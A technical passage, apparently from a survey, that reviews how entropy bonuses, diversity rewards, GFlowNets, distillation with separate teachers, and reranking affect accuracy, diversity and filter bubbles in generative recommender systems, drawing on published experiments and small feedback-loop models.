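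RISER stops adjusting a title's score for its length. It draws twenty titles per history and removes duplicates, leaving up to sixteen. It replaces the ordinary KL penalty with KL-Cov, which restrains the tokens whose updates reduce entropy most. It also gives less weight to tokens that have only one valid continuation, such as those at the end of a title that the first few words already identify.

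Finally, RISER also uses groups with no hit for training, which were the majority early on. It pairs the logged item with each wrong title and trains the model to prefer the logged one. It does this with SimPO, which resembles DPO but needs no reference model.

The table shows the results on video games as Ding and colleagues added the changes one after another. The last column gives the average relative gain in NDCG@5, NDCG@10 and NDCG@20 over the supervised starting model.

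| Each row adds to the one above | NDCG@10 | HR@10 | Average NDCG gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | 0.0444 | 7.14% | – |
| GRPO | 0.0539 | 8.22% | 23.0% |
| No length adjustment | 0.0540 | 8.20% | 23.5% |
| De-duplicated sampling | 0.0561 | 8.54% | 27.6% |
| KL-Cov | 0.0573 | 8.68% | 30.2% |
| Less weight on predictable tokens | 0.0582 | 8.96% | 31.7% |
| SimPO on groups without a hit | 0.0598 | 9.02% | 36.0% |

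Adding KL-Cov raised the average NDCG gain from 27.6% to 30.2%. Across 5,000 test histories, HR@10 rose by seven hits, from 427 to 434, and HR@5 fell by one. Differences this small could well be chance. KL-Cov also replaced the ordinary KL penalty, so this step probably combines two changes, and its benefit might have been different if it had come before de-duplication. The safest reading is that KL-Cov didn't reduce accuracy and may have helped a little.

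Ding and colleagues penalised 0.5% of tokens, 25 times the share in the original work on mathematical reasoning. This fits the earlier point that recommenders need a larger share.

With all the changes in place, RISER's entropy stayed steady and its HR@1 kept improving. This can't be attributed to KL-Cov alone, because the entropy comparison is between the complete method and plain GRPO. De-duplicated sampling may have contributed as much, since repeated draws give the most common item extra updates.

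The step-by-step test also covers only video games, the dataset on which RISER did best. RISER's HR@10 was higher than the strongest competing method's by 26% on video games, 8% on toys and under 3% on books, where the difference was nine users in 5,000.

Ding and colleagues present better results for unpopular items as evidence that their method reduces popularity bias. On video games, for users whose next item was among the less popular 80% of the catalogue, HR@10 rose by 126% and NDCG@10 by 185%. These gains are measured against the supervised starting model rather than plain GRPO, which produced nearly two-thirds of the overall NDCG gain and may have produced much of this one too.

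A higher hit rate on unpopular items means that more of them reached the right people, but it doesn't measure how many different games users saw or whether different users saw the same ones. Ding and colleagues measured entropy and accuracy, but not coverage or list diversity.

Even so, RISER and the Google test don't necessarily conflict. RISER's baseline was unstable, and its accuracy fell when entropy collapsed, much as the digit agent lost reward when it stopped using three labels. Preventing such a collapse can improve accuracy. If a policy already trains well, as Google's apparently did, extra entropy mostly moves probability from better items to worse ones.

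### Recommending items that the logs don't cover

An entropy bonus also gives some probability to items with no history, such as a newly released film. The loss of accuracy is then harder to predict, because the logs contain no user responses to these items. Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025) studied this risk with simulated users in *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*. They cite the Google test as evidence that entropy regularisation improves long-term engagement, but the engagement gains in that test came from its other arms.

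Their first simulation used 1,000 films from MovieLens, but the old policy could recommend only 800 of them. A neural network fitted to real ratings simulated the users' responses. The new policies learned from 500,000 logged recommendations and all had the same entropy bonus, weighted 0.1 against 0.9 for reward. A policy counted as unsafe if it earned less than 95% of the old policy's reward.

The ordinary learning method's results depended heavily on how good the old policy was. The method earned 42% more than the old policy when that policy was worse than random, but when the old policy was close to the best possible, the method earned 19% less and was unsafe in all thirty runs. Kiyohara and colleagues trace the failures to the model that predicted rewards, which rated the new films as highly as the familiar ones even when the new films were worse.

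They also tested a method that computes a cautious lower estimate of a policy's reward from separate log data, and keeps the policy closer to the old one if that estimate is too low. A staged version deploys several policies in turn. When the early policies get more reward than the safety limit requires, later ones can give up the excess to recommend new items.

In a second experiment, the task was to recommend a suitable label for each document in a dataset. Of the 10,000 labels, 2,000 were new. The table gives each method's reward as a share of the old policy's reward, and the share of its recommendations that went to new labels.

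| Method, all with the entropy bonus | Reward, poor old policy | New labels | Reward, near-optimal old policy | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 84% | 16.7% | 56% | 13.1% |
| One deployment with the safety check | 109% | 9.1% | 104% | 1.1% |
| Five deployments with the safety check | 103% | 10.8% | 97% | 2.4% |

All three methods had the same entropy bonus, and no run omitted it, so the 44% loss in the first row does not measure the bonus's effect, which remains unknown. The experiment does show that surrounding safeguards can matter far more than the bonus. It measured reward and the use of new items, but not the variety within lists.

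The nominal weight is also a poor guide to how strongly the entropy bonus affected the learned policies. In the film simulation, a random policy would earn an average reward of about 0.25 and the best possible policy about 0.31. Random choice among 1,000 films has an entropy of 6.9 nats, so it scores about 0.92 under the stated objective, while always picking the best film scores only 0.28. A policy that fully optimised this objective would therefore be close to random. Some of the learned policies earned an average reward of about 0.28, clearly more than random choice would, which suggests that training stopped well short of that optimum.

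### Learning more by showing worse lists

Wei and Liu separate two effects of entropy that most tests combine. Their system samples the shares it recommends, with an entropy weight α, and learns a user's attitude to risk from the order of clicks. They simulated 580 rounds with one cautious investor and 463 American companies, showing eight shares in each round.

They evaluated both the eight shares the system rated highest and the eight it displayed after sampling. For each list, they added up the differences between each share's position and its place in the investor's true ranking, so a perfect list scores zero. The figures below are averages over all rounds in a version without mistaken clicks.

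| α | Eight shares believed best | Eight shares displayed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.3 | 49.3 |
| 0.02 | 6.5 | 91.9 |
| 0.03 | 6.8 | 109.0 |

Doubling α from 0.01 to 0.02 improved what the system learned by less than one place in total, but it made the displayed lists worse by 43 places, or more than five per share. Raising α again made both worse. Stronger exploration therefore brought only a tiny benefit here, and it gave the user worse lists in every round.

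Ranks make the loss in value look larger than it is, however, because the sixth-best of 463 shares may be almost as good as the best. With α at 0.01, the displayed lists scored 99% of the ideal on a measure that accounts for how good each share is and gives more weight to higher positions.

The experiment has no run without an entropy term and doesn't measure diversity. Its single simulated user follows a fixed utility function, which makes learning easier than it would be with real people.

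### Why short trials can misstate the cost

When a recommender explores, users see its unsuccessful choices immediately, but the benefits of successful ones may take months to appear. Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Long-Term Value of Exploration* that an ordinary A/B test can miss these benefits completely. They worked on a Google short-video platform with billions of users.

Suppose 5% of users get a more exploratory recommender. They see many dull new videos and a few excellent ones that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The system learns from their responses and begins to recommend the excellent ones to everyone, including the control group. Both groups now have better videos, so comparing them shows the harm from the dull videos but not the shared benefit. A small group of users also can't generate enough responses to change which videos are recommended across a whole catalogue.

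Su and colleagues therefore split the catalogue as well as the users. For example, 5% of users explore 5% of the videos, and a separate 5% of users see a different 5% under the normal system. Neither group can benefit from the other's discoveries. The proportions match so that each video gets about as much exploration as it would in a full launch. They often put all of a creator's videos in the same group so that one creator's success doesn't affect both sides.

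The exploratory system reserved some slots for new or rarely watched videos. Once a video received enough positive responses, it was no longer eligible for these slots and had to compete normally. Su and colleagues then counted how many videos reached a given number of further positive responses.

Within seven days, 119% more videos passed 100 responses than in the control group, and 59% more passed 1,000. Over three months, the number that passed 10,000, 1 million and 10 million rose by 48%, 51% and 54% respectively. Exploration thus found videos with very large potential audiences as well as small ones. The seven-day gap also widened over time, partly because creators in the exploratory group made more videos that attracted an audience.

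In a separate four-week experiment, Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from each user to test how catalogue size affects satisfaction. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the drop grew over the four weeks. It was roughly proportional to the reduction in the number of videos that found an audience. Su and colleagues infer that increasing that number would make users happier, though they acknowledge that the benefit may level off. The inference is plausible, but the experiment only removed videos, and removing good videos could hurt more than adding the same number would help.

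They also ran a six-week test of a ranking model that adds random variation where its predictions are uncertain. The test split only the users, as conventional trials do. Positive responses to new videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age, and users responded well to 1.25% more topics. The number of satisfied daily users also rose, so exploration doesn't always appear to worsen results in a conventional trial.

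Neither system used an entropy bonus, which might not bring the same benefits. Reserved slots go to new and rarely watched videos that resemble what the user has enjoyed, and uncertainty-based ranking concentrates on items on which the model has little data. A plain entropy bonus also gives probability to items that existing data already show to be poor. In the 2021 test, the policy could choose only from items already among the most popular of the past two days, so the bonus was unlikely to surface completely new ones.

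The disappointing live result for entropy therefore may or may not improve in a longer test that splits the catalogue. The offline tests of RISER can't settle this either, because they only cover prediction of each user's next choice and don't involve retraining the model on responses to new recommendations. Finding out whether a bonus changes individual users' exposure over time would need separate measurements.

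### Gains, costs and gaps

Only the Google test isolates an entropy bonus in a working service. The last row of the table concerns exploration without an entropy term.

| Test | Gain | Cost | Gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Google platform | Pairs sharing a topic fell from 21.6% to 18.3% (α = 0.1) or 13.9% (α = 0.5) | Offline accuracy fell by 9% or 24%; no significant live gain in enjoyment, and slightly worse results at 0.5 | Policy entropy; effects on the catalogue |
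| Starnes and colleagues, 50 music tracks | More tracks in use and higher reward | None found | Real users; large catalogues |
| Gao and colleagues, DORL | Less dominance by popular categories and higher satisfaction in simulation | Not comparable, because the term uses the logged policy's entropy | Effect of an ordinary bonus |
| Ding and colleagues, KL-Cov in RISER | Average NDCG gain rose from 27.6% to 30.2% | None clear; HR@5 fell by one hit in 5,000 | Coverage and list diversity; KL-Cov's separate effect on entropy |
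| Kiyohara and colleagues, new items | New items received recommendations | Reward between 56% and 142% of the old policy's, depending on the method and the old policy | Any run without the bonus |
| Wei and Liu, one simulated investor | Error in the learned top eight fell from 7.3 to 6.5 places (α from 0.01 to 0.02) | Error in the displayed eight rose from 49 to 92 places | Diversity; real users; a run without the bonus |
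| Su and colleagues, reserved slots | About 50% more videos reached large audiences within three months | Ordinary trials can show the short-term cost without the shared benefit | An entropy bonus tested in the same way |

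## Other ways to keep recommendations diverse

An entropy bonus ignores how similar items are. Other methods reward dissimilar items, change what the model learns about unpopular ones, or rearrange the list after the policy has produced it. In the Google test, reward shaping gave as much topic diversity as an entropy bonus of 0.5 and lost less accuracy. The recommender studies below compared their methods with ordinary training, but none tested its method against an entropy bonus under equal conditions, so a well-chosen bonus might have done as well.

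### Six films in two categories

Suppose the service can offer Ana four science-fiction films (*Arrival*, *Solaris*, *Contact* and *Interstellar*) and two family films (*Paddington* and *Babe*). She would enjoy all six equally. The table gives three kinds of entropy, in nats, for four policies.

| Policy | Over films | Over categories | Allowing for similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four science-fiction films, 1/4 each | 1.39 | 0 | 0.08 |
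| *Arrival* and *Paddington*, 1/2 each | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| All six films, 1/6 each | 1.79 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Half to each category, split evenly within it | 1.73 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

An ordinary bonus uses the entropy over films, so it gives a higher score to a policy that never shows Ana a family film than to one that splits evenly between *Arrival* and *Paddington*. The best policy under the bonus gives all six films the same probability. Science fiction then gets two-thirds of the recommendations because the catalogue has more of it. Its share would rise to 88% if the service bought ten more science fiction films.

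The last column uses a formula from *Geometric Entropic Exploration* (2021), which proposes it for exploration by reinforcement-learning agents in general:

H_k(π) = −Σ π(i) log [Σ k(i, j) π(j)], with the inner sum over all items j.

Here k(i, j) is the similarity of items i and j, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If every item is similar only to itself, the formula gives ordinary entropy. The table assumes a similarity of 0.9 within a category and 0 between categories, which makes the best policy very close to an even split between the two categories. Someone has to supply the similarities, however, and a poor set of embeddings (the vectors that represent items) would reward the wrong kind of variety.

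Semantic IDs offer a cruder substitute. Item entropy is a sum of terms, one for each code, so a team could give the first code's term more weight. In *KuaiRecV2* (2026), a measure of the variety among generated code sequences rose from 12.5 at the first code to 42.8 at the third, but only to 48.7 at the eighth. The paper suggests choosing for each user whether to vary items within a first code or across first codes. This helps only if the first codes match distinctions that users care about.

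### Rewards that include diversity

A more direct approach is to put diversity into the reward. Stamenković, Karatzoglou and colleagues (2021), in *Choosing the Best of Both Worlds*, did this for four conventional recommenders on data from online shops. Each model learned to predict the next click as usual, while extra output layers learned to estimate three rewards:

- **Accuracy:** 1 for the item the user clicked.
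- **Diversity:** one minus the cosine similarity between the model's top recommendation and the last item clicked.
- **Novelty:** 1 if the top recommendation was outside the most popular 10% of items.

The extra layers influenced the model only during training. The method needs item embeddings and popularity counts, but no categories.

Training with the accuracy reward alone reduced the coverage of the top-ten lists in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. Training with all three rewards raised both coverage and HR@10 above their levels without reinforcement learning in all eight. For SASRec on one dataset, the accuracy reward alone raised HR@10 from 30.9% to 33.0% but cut coverage from 63% to 55%, while the three rewards together raised HR@10 to 35.2% and coverage to 67%. Rewarding novelty alone made the recommendations less accurate.

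These are good results, but the diversity reward depends only on the top recommendation and the last click. If Ana has just watched *Alien*, a list of ten similar comedies can earn the full reward. The reported gains are in coverage and in less repetition within a session, neither of which measures variety within a single list.

The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a current way to reward diversity in GRPO. The model writes its reasoning and then generates several items from it. The reward is higher if the reasoning leads to both the logged item and a varied set. All items generated from one piece of reasoning share the same diversity factor, so the item that made the set varied gets no more credit from that factor than the others.

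Developers can also add a diversity term directly to the training loss. In *EAGER* (2026), a system that recommends search queries, such a term lowered a top-one hit rate from 78.3% to 78.0% and raised the share of distinct word pairs from 78.9% to 83.0%. That is a small loss of accuracy for the variety gained, but the same search can be worded in many ways, so variety probably reduces accuracy less there than it would in film recommendations.

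### Sampling in proportion to reward

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, aim for a policy that picks each item with a probability proportional to its reward R(i). For semantic IDs, one common loss is

[log Z + log π(i | x) − log R(i)]²,

where Z is a learned constant. The loss is zero for every item only when π(i | x) = R(i) / Z. An item with half the reward of the best one then gets half its probability, whereas plain reinforcement learning would eventually drop it.

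Sampling in proportion to a reward R is equivalent to using an entropy bonus, because setting r to log R and α to 1 in exp(r/α) gives R. This was already known for objects that can be built in only one way, as semantic IDs are. Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, extended it to objects that can be built in several ways. They also found that ordinary entropy-regularised algorithms could compete with specialised GFlowNet methods, though they did not test recommendation tasks. *SkillFlow* (2026) makes the bonus adjustable. Sampling in proportion to R^β corresponds to using log R as the reward and giving the entropy bonus a weight of 1/β.

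The logarithm matters in a large catalogue. In the earlier example of 10,000 films, where only *Arrival* and *Solaris* have expected rewards above zero (0.6 and 0.4), reward-proportional sampling recommends them 60% and 40% of the time, while a plain entropy bonus recommends *Solaris* at most 2.4% of the time. But this result depends on the other rewards being almost zero. If each of the other films had an expected reward of just 0.001, *Arrival* and *Solaris* together would get only 9% of the recommendations. Squaring the rewards would raise their combined share to 98%, but would change the split between them from 60:40 to 69:31.

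Taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the rewards, so a service that sorts by probability gains nothing at the optimum. *Generative Flow Network for Listwise Recommendation* (2023) illustrates this with simulated users. On film data, lists sampled from the trained policy covered 88 different films per batch and earned an average reward of 2.05. When the same method always took the highest-scoring film, the lists covered 16 films and earned 2.17. A conventional recommender covered 14 and earned 2.07. On short videos, sampling raised coverage from 21 items to 416 and lowered the reward from 2.41 to 2.21.

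Reward-proportional training also avoids a problem with entropy bonuses computed separately at each code. *Process-Supervised LLM Recommenders via Flow-guided Tuning* (2025) arranges item titles in a prefix tree and gives each branch the total reward of the items below it. Suppose *Arrival* and *Solaris* share a first code and have a reward of 1.0 each, while *Heat* has its own first code and a reward of 0.95. The shared code should then get 68% of the probability, or 34% for each of its films, and *Heat* should get 32%. This keeps the films in order of reward, whereas the separate bonus put *Heat* first.

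The rewards in that study were item frequencies in the training data, adjusted with SASRec scores. On the CDs dataset, NDCG@5 rose from 0.057 under supervised training to 0.070, and the entropy of the words in recommended titles rose from 5.9 to 7.9. Raising the temperature of the supervised model, the study's closest equivalent to an entropy control, gave an NDCG@5 of 0.050 and a word entropy of 6.2. Some of the accuracy gain may come from the SASRec scores, which the supervised model didn't have. Word entropy is only a rough measure of how many different items people saw.

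On CDs, the flow-trained model kept its advantage after reinforcement learning with PPO, with a word entropy of 7.6 compared with 5.7 for the supervised model. After S-DPO, the supervised model's entropy was slightly higher, at 8.5 compared with 8.3.

In *GFlowGR*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to semantic IDs and Taobao's search advertising. For each user history, they add other items to the logged one and compute each item's reward from the user's interactions, a collaborative-filtering score and the number of codes it shares with the logged item. Training combines the GFlowNet loss with the usual supervised loss. On beauty products, HR@10 was 6.7%, compared with 5.4% for supervised training, 5.9% for GRPO and 6.1% for S-DPO. Removing the collaborative-filtering model made almost no difference.

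The gains in diversity were much smaller. Across the catalogue, the standard deviation of items' chances of being recommended was 2.2% lower than under supervised training. In a 15-day live test, item coverage rose by 0.11% and revenue by 0.43%. Wang and colleagues don't report diversity for the GRPO model. The reward for shared codes may partly explain the small gains in diversity, because it favours items similar to the logged one. It improved accuracy but probably limits variety across categories.

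### Separate teachers for popular and unpopular items

In *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation*, Yi, Lin and colleagues (2026) address popularity bias with a method called HERO. HERO builds on distillation, in which a student model generates items and learns to match a teacher's probabilities for every possible next code. If the teacher favours popular items, the student learns to favour them too, so it generates fewer unpopular items and gets less feedback on them.

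HERO uses two teachers, which requires popularity counts but no categories:

1. Split the training examples by whether the next item was popular (head) or not (tail).
2. Train one teacher on all the head examples and 10% of the tail examples, and the other on the reverse mixture.
3. For each example, let the student generate items and match the probabilities of the teacher for that example's group.
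4. For tail examples, also match the tail teacher along the codes of the logged item, which the student might never have generated.

Training also keeps the ordinary supervised loss. The service runs only the student. The table gives results for 1688, a Chinese wholesale platform. Imbalance is zero when head and tail items get exposure in proportion to users' clicks on them.

| Training | Hit rate in top 240 | Hit rate, tail items | Imbalance |
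|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | 57.4% | 53.0% | 0.65 |
| GRPO | 56.9% | 50.0% | 0.76 |
| Standard distillation | 57.9% | 53.0% | 0.72 |
| HERO | 58.2% | 54.2% | 0.39 |
| HERO with the head teacher only | 57.2% | 49.8% | 2.74 |
| HERO with the tail teacher only | 54.6% | 53.4% | 0.48 |

HERO improved both accuracy and balance, and comparisons with single-teacher variants show that choosing the teacher separately for each example matters. Ordinary supervised training did not match HERO, even when tail examples had up to eight times the weight of head examples. A large imbalance can remain, however. On Amazon beauty products, head items' exposure relative to demand was 14.2 times that of tail items in the supervised starting model and still 13.4 times after HERO. On MovieLens, the ratio fell from 6.7 to 3.5.

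Yi and colleagues ran a 15-day live test on 1688's homepage in September and October 2026. The value of goods sold was 3.4% higher than with the existing generative recommender (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 6.1%), and unpopular items got more exposure and clicks. The control group used the model as it was before this extra training, and no group received standard distillation, so the gains could have come from further training rather than from using two teachers. More exposure for unpopular items also doesn't guarantee that any one person sees varied recommendations.

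### Using the reward model only where it is reliable

A reward model learned from past exposure can push a policy towards popular items even when the user wanted something else. In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied how often a production ranking model at the retailer JD gave useful guidance. They generated 50 candidates for each user history and compared where the policy and the ranking model placed the logged item. On average, the ranking model placed it only half a position higher than the policy did.

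The ranking model's effect varied widely between histories. Where the policy had placed the logged item outside its top third, the ranking model moved it up by 11 places. If the ranking model also separated the logged item clearly from irrelevant ones, the gain was 23 places, but only 12% of histories met both conditions.

AdaGRPO trains on every history with the supervised loss and adds the GRPO loss only when both conditions hold. The second condition is that the reward model ranks the logged item in the top third and five items generated for other users in the bottom tenth. These checks need the logged item and the reward scores, but no categories, embeddings or popularity counts. At the end of training, HR@10 was 11.6%, compared with 11.0% before tuning, 10.4% for plain GRPO and 11.1% for a fixed mixture of GRPO and supervised training.

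In a live test lasting about a week, the number of product categories shown rose by 0.25% and the number clicked by 0.28%. This is reassuring but weak evidence that the filter protects diversity. In an earlier test, the fixed mixture also raised both numbers, by 0.14% and 0.16%. The two tests ran in different weeks against different controls, so they don't show that AdaGRPO caused the larger gains.

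The filter may also have a drawback for unpopular items. A reward model trained on exposure logs is least likely to rank these items highly, so their examples will often fail the second condition and contribute only to the supervised loss. This avoids harmful updates but doesn't correct an existing popularity bias.

### Reranking the finished list

Reranking leaves the policy alone and chooses a varied list from its candidates. It needs a relevance score for each item and a measure of similarity, usually from embeddings or categories. Maximal marginal relevance, as *QD-Rec* (2026) describes it, builds the list one item at a time. At each step it adds the item with the highest value of

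γ rel(i) − (1 − γ) max sim(i, j), with the maximum over items j already in the list.

Suppose *Arrival* has a relevance of 1.0, *Solaris* 0.9, *Contact* 0.85, *Interstellar* 0.8, *Paddington* 0.6 and *Babe* 0.5, with the same similarities as before. *Arrival* comes first. With γ at 0.7, *Solaris* scores 0.63 − 0.27 = 0.36 and *Paddington* scores 0.42, so *Paddington* comes second and *Solaris* third. With γ at 0.8, *Solaris* comes second. The optimal policy under an entropy bonus would still rank the films by relevance.

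A determinantal point process (DPP) scores a whole set of items by the determinant of its similarity matrix, which is larger when the items are less alike. For two items with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². The method differs from marginal relevance when there are three or more items. If a film's embedding lies exactly halfway between those of two unrelated films already in the list, its similarity to each is 0.71. Marginal relevance applies only a moderate penalty, but the determinant is zero because the film's embedding is a linear combination of the other two.

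Finding the best set exactly takes a lot of computation, as *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (2026) explains, so services usually add items greedily. *Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process to Improve Recommendation Diversity* (2017) made the greedy method much faster and reported a better balance of relevance and diversity than competing methods. The greedy method always returns the same list for the same input. *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes* (2025) points out that every new user then sees the same first set, which can narrow the data the service collects. Its system draws sets at random from the DPP instead.

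How much accuracy reranking loses depends on γ, and a team can measure the loss on held-out data without retraining. The team can also confine the loss to part of the list. Marginal relevance can change every position after the first, but in a test on financial assets, *One Basket, Many Experts* (2026) kept the top of the list fixed and diversified only the last few positions. At the levels of relevance a provider would accept, this gave better results than marginal relevance.

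A reranker can only reorder the candidates that the policy supplies. If tuning has removed whole categories from the top 500, a reranker that receives those 500 candidates can't bring them back. *DEGR* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this limit in JD's recommender, where a fixed and sometimes poor set of candidates restricts how much reordering can help.

### Choosing a remedy

Reranking is usually the easiest remedy because it needs no training and a team can reverse it immediately. It is enough when the candidates are varied and only the final list is narrow. Otherwise the team has to change an earlier stage, which it can find with the diagnostic tests. If that means retraining the model, it would be useful to compare the new method with an entropy bonus, using the same supervised starting model, data and number of steps for both, because published work doesn't establish which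 would do better.

| What the tests show | Remedy to try first | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Varied candidates, repetitive final lists | Reranking | Embeddings or categories |
| Good items lost during beam search | A wider search at the first code | More computation at that step |
| Supervised start already favours popular items | Separate teachers, or SPRec's use of the model's own recommendations as rejected items | Popularity counts for the teachers; nothing extra for SPRec |
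| Reward model favours the same items for everyone | Centred or standardised scores | Each item's scores over many users |
| Reward model helps on some histories and misleads on others | AdaGRPO's filter | Logged items and reward scores |
| Exposure narrows even with a random reward | A lower learning rate | A new training run |
| Repeated draws reinforce items that are already common | De-duplicated sampling, as in RISER, then an entropy bonus | More draws per history |
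| The highest-reward policy is itself too narrow, and the service samples | Reward-proportional training, or an entropy bonus limited to plausible items | Rewards near zero for irrelevant items, or a list of plausible ones |
| The highest-reward policy is itself too narrow, and the service sorts | Diversity in the reward | Embeddings, categories or popularity counts |

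## Testing whether filter bubbles shrink

A filter bubble is a narrowing of exposure over time, so a more diverse list on one day doesn't show that the bubble has shrunk. Suppose Ana's streaming service adds an entropy bonus in March, and her list that evening covers six genres instead of four. If her list would lose one genre a month with or without the bonus, then in June it covers three genres instead of one. The bonus gave her two more genres on every date but didn't slow the narrowing.

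Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, found a similar pattern in simulations based on 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 Last.fm listeners. Each simulated user took a recommended item with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose independently. The recommender was regularly retrained on these choices. When the final states of different runs were compared, users with higher adoption rates could appear to consume a wider range of items. But within each run, the range shrank over time with every recommender. The adoption rate mainly affected the initial diversity of consumption and had little effect on the decline.

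### A two-topic feedback model

A small model shows how a bonus can make lists more varied and still leave a filter bubble. Suppose the service offers Ana only science fiction and westerns, in equal numbers, and x is the share of science fiction in what she sees. She watches whatever appears, so the next round of training gives science fiction a reward of x and westerns a reward of 1 − x. The best policy under an entropy bonus makes each topic's probability proportional to exp(r/α), so the next share of science fiction is

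x′ = exp(x/α) / [exp(x/α) + exp((1 − x)/α)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(2x − 1)/α)].

This is the logistic function of (2x − 1)/α. An even split reproduces itself, because x = 0.5 gives x′ = 0.5. The slope there is 1/(2α), so each round multiplies a small imbalance by 1/(2α). The multiplier is 0.83 when α is 0.6, so the imbalance shrinks towards zero, but it is 1.25 when α is 0.4, so the imbalance grows. Even exposure is therefore stable only when α exceeds 0.5. Below that, one topic's share grows until it settles at a new level. The table starts with 55% science fiction.

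| α | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 62% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.4 | 56% | 64% | 79% | 86% |
| 0.6 | 54% | 52% | 51% | 50% |

After one round, an α of 0.4 looks almost as good as 0.6. Several more rounds of retraining show that only 0.4 leads to a filter bubble. The middle row also shows why a single varied list has little lasting effect. If Ana's share of science fiction had settled at 86% and the service cut it to 55% for one day, it would be back up to 79% ten rounds later.

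The threshold of 0.5 applies only to this illustrative model. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would raise it to 5. The model's most important assumption is that Ana's responses depend entirely on what she is shown. If half of each topic's reward came from a fixed, equal liking for both, the threshold would fall to 0.25. If boredom made a topic's reward fall as its share rose, an imbalance would reverse instead of growing, and with a small α her exposure would swing back and forth between the topics.

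The model also assumes that every round of training reaches the optimum, that the service samples from the policy instead of sorting by probability, and that both topics have the same number of films.

In the two-topic model, the rewards change but Ana's underlying taste has no separate role. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, let tastes themselves move. They represent a user's tastes p and an item q as vectors of length one, and measure liking by the inner product p·q. Each viewing moves the user towards items they like and away from items they dislike:

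p′ ∝ p + η(p·q)q.

Suppose Ana's liking for a western is 0.1 and η is 0.1. If she watches only that film, her liking passes 0.9 after 32 viewings. A recommender that maximises enjoyment can therefore do well by picking almost anything a user mildly likes and repeating it until the user's tastes adapt.

Dean and Morgenstern also show how to compute a mix of items that keeps a user's tastes roughly where they started. The mix depends on those tastes, and choosing items at random doesn't achieve the same result. They cite a proof by Hązła and colleagues that, under the same rule, people who all see the same randomly chosen content almost surely end up at one of two opposite poles. Varied exposure therefore doesn't guarantee varied tastes if people respond this way. That is an empirical question, and Dean and Morgenstern also cite evidence of boredom, which has the opposite effect.

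### Fifteen cycles with generative recommenders

RecLoop, a June 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, is the most relevant closed-loop simulation for semantic-ID recommenders because it includes two of them, TIGER and OneRec, alongside SASRec and Mamba4Rec, which score whole items. A language model with eight billion parameters simulated each user, using a profile based on a real Amazon customer's purchases and a memory of the simulated user's last five choices. In each of 15 cycles, the recommender showed every user five products, the user picked one, and the recommender retrained on the enlarged histories. The language model revised each profile every five cycles. The simulation had 4,905 users for office products and 19,412 for toys.

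On office products, all four recommenders ended with less variety of categories within users' lists than they started with. The same was true on toys, except that OneRec's entropy over the finest categories stayed about 50% above its first-cycle value. Exposure generally became more unequal across the catalogue. The table gives the overlap between users' lists (Jaccard similarity) in the last cycle and the Gini coefficient for toys in the first and last cycles.

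| Recommender | Overlap, office products | Overlap, toys | Gini, toys, cycle 1 | Gini, toys, cycle 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 | 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 | 0.760 |
| TIGER | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 | 0.970 |
| OneRec | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 | 0.916 |

On office products, two SASRec users typically had almost two of their five products in common, while two OneRec users shared less than one. Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to filter bubbles. The results on toys are less consistent. OneRec's lists overlapped most at the end, after a spike to 0.103 in the fourth cycle. SASRec's Gini coefficient rose far more than TIGER's, but TIGER began with a more unequal distribution than SASRec ever reached. A team choosing between SASRec and TIGER would need to decide whether it cares more about the increase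 in inequality or its level.

Diversity fell most in the coarser codes of the semantic IDs. TIGER's entropy on office products fell by 54% at the first code, 40% at the second and 13% at the third. The ten most common first codes rose from 27% to 87% of all exposure. OneRec's losses were smaller and more even, at 18%, 19% and 13%. TIGER's users thus saw fewer regions of the catalogue, but still a fair amount of variety within each. That remaining variety could largely satisfy an entropy bonus computed over items.

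On toys, the larger version of OneRec kept more variety. By the last cycle, the version with three billion parameters was still using 129 of the 256 possible first codes and 233 of the third, compared with 63 and 70 for the version with half a billion. The difference was weaker on office products. The source of the codes also mattered, but not consistently. On office products, TIGER lost more of its fine-grained variety with codes built from purchasing patterns than with codes built from product descriptions. On toys, the purchase-based codes did slightly better at OneRec's finer levels.

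All four recommenders used supervised training only. The feedback loop can therefore narrow exposure and create a filter bubble without the entropy loss from reinforcement learning that an entropy bonus is meant to counter. A bonus would have to counteract both the tuning and logs that become narrower with every cycle. RecLoop can't show whether tuning makes the loop worse, and Yang and colleagues leave open the effect of an explicit diversity term.

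### Adding randomness over many rounds

A limited search found no test of how an entropy bonus affects users' exposure over time, in simulation or with real people. The six-week growth in users' topics at Google came from reward shaping. The nearest substitute is a simulation of random sampling in *When Algorithms Mirror Minds* (Tang, Huang and Sang, 2025). Its recommender drew 20 items with probabilities proportional to exp(score/T), which is the form of the best policy under an entropy bonus. This sampling is a reasonable stand-in for a policy fully optimised under such a bonus, but training usually stops well short of that.

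The simulated users were based on two product-review sites, Ciao and Epinions, with 28 and 27 categories respectively. Users tended to approve of items that matched their interests, and their interests then moved towards the items they had approved of. On Ciao, a higher temperature kept the category entropy of the lists higher, but entropy still fell over time at every temperature shown. The two-topic model produces the same pattern when the bonus is increased but stays below the threshold.

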